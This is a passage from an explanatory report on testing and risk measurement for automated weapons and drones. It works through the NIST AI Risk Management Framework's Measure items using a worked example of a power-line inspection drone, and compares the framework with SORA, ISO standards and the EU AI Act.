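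People can learn from a weapon's use in combat only if someone collects the evidence and acts on it. In its report for 2004, DOT&E said it had still not received enough data from the 2003 war to evaluate the Patriot's performance fully. Combat results are also hard to assess. After the 1991 Gulf War, early reports credited the Patriot with a near-perfect interception rate, but Boese notes that government auditors found the strongest evidence for only about 9% of the claimed interceptions. During that war, a timing error that grew with continuous use caused a Patriot to miss a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers already knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

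Lessons drawn quickly from an accident can also be wrong. Units had adopted the standby procedure within about ten days of the Tornado's loss, and it contributed to the shootdown of the F/A-18. Testing the procedure for an hour in a simulator, with a confused order included, might have exposed the flaw.

The opposing view is that testers independent of the programme's managers should look for such failures before anyone dies. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 for this purpose. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, saying a review had found redundant work. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but fewer outsiders now check them.

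Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California that summer, and that a second one had run into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. The accidents give little indication of how often such boats fail, but they revealed faults in how the boats' systems communicated while the only vessels nearby were part of the tests.

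Neither side's evidence establishes how quickly every weapon should be fielded. When a cheap surveillance drone crashes in a field, it does little harm and its makers learn something, so quick fielding is probably the better test for that kind of failure. Quick fielding is riskier when a weapon must identify friendly aircraft, because the first clear sign of a fault may be a pilot's death. The Patriot's history also weakens the claim that testing alone prevents such deaths, since exercises had revealed the main faults years before the shootdowns. An independent testing office can help only if a bad result delays the weapon or changes how troops may use it.

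Friendly fire still happens. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile, and on 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s. All the crews survived. Days after the second incident, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that accounts still differed on whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter had fired. Until investigators establish which it was, the loss of the F-15s is not evidence for or against automation.

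## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks to be measured

Exercises had revealed the Patriot's main faults years before it shot down friendly aircraft, but the Army did not fix them in time. A risk-management framework gives an organisation a procedure for deciding which risks to measure, who sees the results and who must act on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, as a 2020 law had directed. The framework is voluntary and applies to AI of every kind, from chatbots to drones.

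NIST divides the work into four functions:

| Function | What the organisation does | Example for a drone operator |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Names the executive who answers for the decision to fly |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the harm it could do | Lists what could happen if the drone lost power over a street |
| Measure | Analyses and tracks those risks | Counts losses of control in test flights |
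| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead and how to treat the risks | Fits a parachute, changes the route or cancels the flights |

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 72 items, 22 of them under Measure. Organisations may choose the items that suit them, and NIST warns the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

### Measuring the risks of an inspection drone

Take the three-metre drone that inspects power lines in a suburb, beyond its pilot's sight. With credit for sheltering and a parachute, it needs SAIL III under SORA. Suppose that it also has a neural network to detect wires and cranes in its path. The operator could apply eight of the Measure items like this:

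| Measure item | Metric | Test | Threshold | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Metrics for the most serious risks | Losses of control per flight hour | 3,000 flight hours without one | Under 1 per 1,000 hours | SORA |
| 1.3 Assessors from outside the development team | Share of operating procedures that a third party has checked | Independent review | All of them | SORA |
| 2.3 Performance in conditions like those of use | Share of obstacles detected too late to stop | 300 staged approaches to cranes and wires | Under 1 in 100 | Operator, working from SORA's rate |
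| 2.5 Validity and its limits | The same share on unfamiliar power lines | 300 approaches in each kind of light and weather | Under 1 in 100 in each | Operator |
| 2.6 Residual risk | Expected deaths per flight hour | Calculation from the crash rate, population and area struck | Under 1 per million hours | SORA |
| 2.6 Failing safely | Time from power loss to parachute release | Power cuts over a test range | 2 seconds | Operator, from the parachute's specifications |
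| 2.4 Monitoring in use | Pylons detected late per 100 flight hours | Review of flight logs | Investigate at 4 | Operator, from trial flights |
| 2.13 Quality of the tests | Share of planted software faults that the tests reveal | Test runs on 20 faulty copies | 19 of 20 | Operator |
| 3.2 Risks without a metric | None agreed for a remote pilot's fading attention | Monthly review of alarms answered late | Any unanswered alarm prompts a review | Operator |

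NIST supplies only the first column. The metrics and tests are illustrations, and another operator could reasonably choose different ones.

Under item 1.1, the operator also documents any risk that it cannot or chooses not to measure. This list can be more informative than the measurements. For example, an entry saying that the risk from cranes on the route had not been measured, written before two of Amazon's drones hit a crane, would have shown whoever approved the flights how much depended on the ground crew's scans.

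Item 1.3 allows the reviewers to be independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so an organization can meet it without outside reviewers. SORA is stricter about operating procedures, which a third party has to check at SAIL III.

For item 2.3, the operator measures performance in conditions "similar to deployment setting(s)". NIST does not specify how similar they must be, or what counts as a pass, but the operator can derive a limit from SORA. Suppose the operator reserves a tenth of the loss-of-control rate allowed at SAIL III for collisions with unmapped obstacles. That tenth is one loss of control per 10,000 hours. If the drone meets an unmapped obstacle once every 100 hours, it can fail to avoid at most one in 100. By the 3/n rule, 300 staged approaches without a collision would support the claim that the drone meets this limit, at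 95% confidence. If unmapped obstacles are twice as common as the operator thinks, the limit falls to one in 200 and the test needs 600 approaches.

The operator must also define what counts as a miss. A drone flying at ten metres per second that takes one second to react and then slows by four metres per second every second needs 22.5 metres to stop. If it first detects a crane at 20 metres, that would therefore count as a miss, even though the network recognised the crane.

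Under item 2.5, the operator demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed. The approaches should include power lines absent from the training data, because a network can do much worse in unfamiliar places, as Daedalean's did. To support the 1% limit separately in bright sun, low sun, cloud and light rain, the operator would need 1,200 approaches in total. It could instead test only in bright sun and cloud, record that limitation and keep the drone grounded in other conditions.

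The pattern of misses matters as well as their number. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which concerns language models, explains that two AI agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. An operator can plan routes away from thin wires if the drone always fails to detect them, but can't plan around misses that follow no pattern.

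### Residual risk and failing safely

Item 2.6 comes closest to requiring proof of safety. Under it, the operator should show that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge.

SORA's target level of safety can serve as the tolerance, but the wording of item 2.6 does not make clear how to judge whether the inspection drone meets it. An operator could cite the British guidance that assumes compliance, while a sceptical reviewer could cite the rough calculation that put this flight at more than double the target.

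The operator needs a separate test of whether the drone fails safely. Suppose the parachute needs 30 metres of height to open and slow the drone. If the drone loses power at 50 metres, it falls the first 20 metres in about two seconds, so the system must detect the failure and release the parachute within that time. If the drone loses power below 30 metres, the parachute cannot open and slow it in time. If the drone spends much of its time that low, the operator may not be able to claim the parachute as a mitigation. Without that mitigation, the flight needs SAIL IV instead of SAIL III. In this case, answering a question from NIST's framework would lead the operator to a stricter requirement under aviation rules.

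### Monitoring, and testing the tests

Item 2.4 covers monitoring once the system is in use. Unmapped cranes are too rare to show quickly whether the detector is getting worse, but the drone passes pylons all the time and the operator knows where they are. Suppose it detected one pylon late per 100 flight hours during trials. If nothing has changed, there is only about a 2% chance of four or more late detections in the next 100 hours, so it would be sensible to investigate at four. Tracking pylons this way would probably reveal a dirty lens or a bad software update, but it could miss a change that affects only cranes.

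Under item 2.13, the operator evaluates its own metrics and tests. For example, engineers could put 20 known faults into copies of the software and count how many the tests detect. If the tests detect only 12, passing them is much weaker evidence that the real software has no faults. Detecting all 20 would still leave some doubt, because engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

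Item 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with existing techniques or have no metric yet. For example, a remote pilot who has watched hundreds of uneventful flights may become slow to respond to an alarm. Laboratory studies of this effect do not give a rate for a particular pilot and control screen, but the operator can still record late responses and look for a trend. The item's wording is weak, since NIST asks organisations only to consider ways of tracking such risks.

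### Who sets the risk tolerance

NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. It tells organisations to follow the existing rules of their industry and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. They then document it under item 1.5 of the Map function. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement, and advises developers to look to fields such as transport and healthcare for guidance on safety.

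A drone operator has less freedom to decide how much risk is tolerable than the framework alone would suggest, because an aviation authority would not accept a limit of, say, one death per 10,000 flight hours. A company that makes a robot for an unregulated use could set almost any limit.

NIST's one firm limit applies to systems that present an unacceptable level of risk, such as when severe harm is already occurring. Developers and users should safely stop developing and deploying such a system until they can manage the risk, though organisations still have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

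### Why NIST considers AI risk hard to measure

NIST is candid about the difficulties. It lists seven, and most of them have already appeared in the cases of drones and cars.

One difficulty is that organisations buy parts from suppliers who measure risk differently. The maker of an obstacle detector might report that it recognises cranes in 99% of images, but the drone operator needs to know how many approaches end in a collision. As with the runway network, the collision rate can't be worked out from the detector's recognition rate alone.

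There is also no consensus on reliable metrics, and NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game them. Risks can emerge after an assessment, as one did with Amazon's software update at Pendleton. A measurement early in development may differ from a later one, and laboratory results may not hold in real use. Systems that nobody can interpret are also harder to assess.

The last difficulty is the human baseline. When a machine replaces a person, assessors need to know how well people do the job, but people and machines do it differently. Researchers already disagree about the right benchmark for Waymo's cars, and the comparison would be even harder for power line inspection. A helicopter crew inspecting a line is itself at risk, whereas a drone has no crew aboard and mostly endangers people on the ground. Switching to drones might therefore reduce total deaths but still leave the residents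 of the suburb worse off.

NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. For example, an operator with no data on jamming has no grounds to record the risk of jamming as zero.

### What NIST has drafted since 2023

NIST has been working on more detailed guidance, in the form of a standard on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates the outline of this standard to 29 July 2025. NIST's *Outline* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the general term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one method of evaluation, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure.

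The outline also says that evaluation results are tied to a particular time, because both AI systems and their surroundings change. It adds that some requirements are too vague to turn into testable criteria, and that "formal verification of large models is not generally achievable". This is consistent with recent work, in which verification tools have proved only narrow properties of large networks.

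The planned standard will not prescribe test methods in detail. NIST intends to submit a draft to the American committee that works with ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. If those bodies take up the draft, NIST will have no more say over the result than any other contributor. A year after the outline appeared, NIST still listed the standard as an outline, although a companion standard on documentation had reached a public draft.

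A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector or use. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced one for services such as power and transport. Its examples include autonomous robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which always respond to a given failure in the same way. A drone that inspects power lines could fit this description. But the announcement is a two-page concept note with no failure rates or test procedures. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that NIST invited companies and other interested parties to help write the profile.

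On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST is adopting under an executive order of 29 September. The diagram in the announcement shows the same four functions as the 2023 framework.

| Document | Published | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | January 2023 | Final |
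| TEVV standard | July 2025 | Outline, as of 30 July 2026 |
| Critical-infrastructure profile | April 2026 | Concept note |
| TEVV-Athlon, a method for designing evaluations | August 2026 | Public draft, with comments due by 6 October |
| Report of a workshop on AI incidents | November 2026 | Final |
| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | December 2026 | Public draft |

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises participants' views and identifies future work, including an update of NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. The report is finished, but it does not specify what a drone operator should measure. The 2023 framework is still the final version for that purpose.

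### TEVV-Athlon

The August draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), is the most practical of these documents. It sets out how organisations can design an assessment around their own objectives. The system goes through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and each Block relates to something the organisation wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes the Blocks as "targeted measurement domains".

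Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. NIST's draft constructs an example assessment to illustrate them. For the inspection drone, they might go as follows:

1. Articulate and organize. The operator states what it needs to know, which is whether the drone can detect a new crane in time to stop during winter inspections.
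2. Define and construct. It decides what to measure and designs the trials.
3. Apply and measure. It flies the trials and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It works out what the results support and what they leave uncertain.

One possible set of Blocks, Events and Tools, with invented results, is:

| Block | Event | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in clear daylight | 300 approaches to a crane | Flight log compared with the crane's surveyed position | No late detections |
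| Detection in low sun | 40 approaches to a crane | The same comparison | No late detections |
| Remote pilot's response | 60 unannounced alarms during routine flights | Alarm log | 3 alarms missed |

By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of late detections is 1% in clear daylight but 7.5% in low sun. The operator's limit is 1%, so the results support flights in clear daylight only. A summary that reported only "340 approaches, no late detections" would make the drone look ready for winter, a mistake the fourth stage should prevent. The pilot's three missed alarms also show that the operator can't rely on a person to catch what the detector misses.

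Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, notes that the draft warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the drone's developers kept adjusting the detector until it recognised the one crane on their test range, its score would rise, but it would be no better at recognising other cranes. NIST recommends combining several kinds of evaluation and testing in the real world.

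The draft gives operators a better way to design a test than the 2023 framework does, but neither sets a pass mark. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

### ISO standards and the EU AI Act

Two international standards also address AI risk management, though neither sets a failure rate for drones. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and auditors can certify the organisation against it. NIST has matched items in its framework to clauses in the final draft of that standard, for instance pairing the regular review of risk management with the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A certificate shows that a drone operator has a process for assessing risk, but not that the drone is safe. ISO/IEC 23894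 gives guidance on managing AI risk and builds on ISO 31000, the general standard from which NIST adapted part of its own definition of risk.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it deals with aircraft and road vehicles mostly through their own laws. Its detailed requirements for high-risk AI, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, do not apply directly to products covered by EU aviation or vehicle-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI are part of this process. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

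In both the American and European approaches, aviation regulators supply the numbers for a drone. A European manufacturer will have to follow the resulting AI rules, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary.

### Whether following the framework shows that a system is safe

Suppose two companies make the same robot mower for public parks, and no regulator has set an acceptable injury rate. One company accepts at most one serious injury per million hours of use, and the other accepts up to one per 10,000 hours. Both could complete all 22 Measure items and document every answer. If the mower seriously injures someone once every 100,000 hours, it meets the second company's limit but not the first's.

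A company can also apply an item in good faith and get the wrong answer. Under item 2.6, for example, Cruise's engineers could have recorded that the car pulls over after a collision as evidence that it fails safely. To apply the item well, someone would have had to ask whether a person could be under the car.

Marks has seen a related problem in technology risk assessments, where organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to go further and use reliability thresholds to inform deployment decisions. They note that aircraft systems must meet specific reliability targets, which depend on the consequences of failure, before entering service.

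The argument for NIST's approach is that no single threshold could suit every industry. One failure per 1,000 hours might be excellent for a film recommender, but it would be disastrous for an airliner's flight controls. Marks considers the flexibility of the TEVV-Athlon draft part of its value, because a fixed list of tests would encourage organisations to focus on passing those tests. The framework can also cover risks that a sector's own method leaves out. For example, SORA scores the danger of a collision or a crash but not the privacy of residents whose gardens the inspection drone films, while the framework has a separate item for privacy under Measure.

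This defence is convincing for drones, because aviation regulators set the risk tolerance that the framework leaves open. It is much weaker for the robot mower, because its makers can choose a tolerance that it already meets. A regulator or an industry body would have to set one before anyone could use the framework to tell a safe mower from a dangerous one.

To find out whether the framework reduces accidents, researchers would need to compare incident rates between organisations that use it and similar ones that do not. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret, because careful companies are more likely to adopt a voluntary framework. A January report by NIST (2026) includes examples of how researchers could evaluate the impact of AI standards.

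A customer or regulator who receives a completed assessment should therefore consider more than the number of items completed. Marks suggests asking what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose its measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it did not test. The inspection drone's operator should already have a list of what it did not test in its records under item 1.1, and if that list is empty, the operator has probably not looked hard enough.
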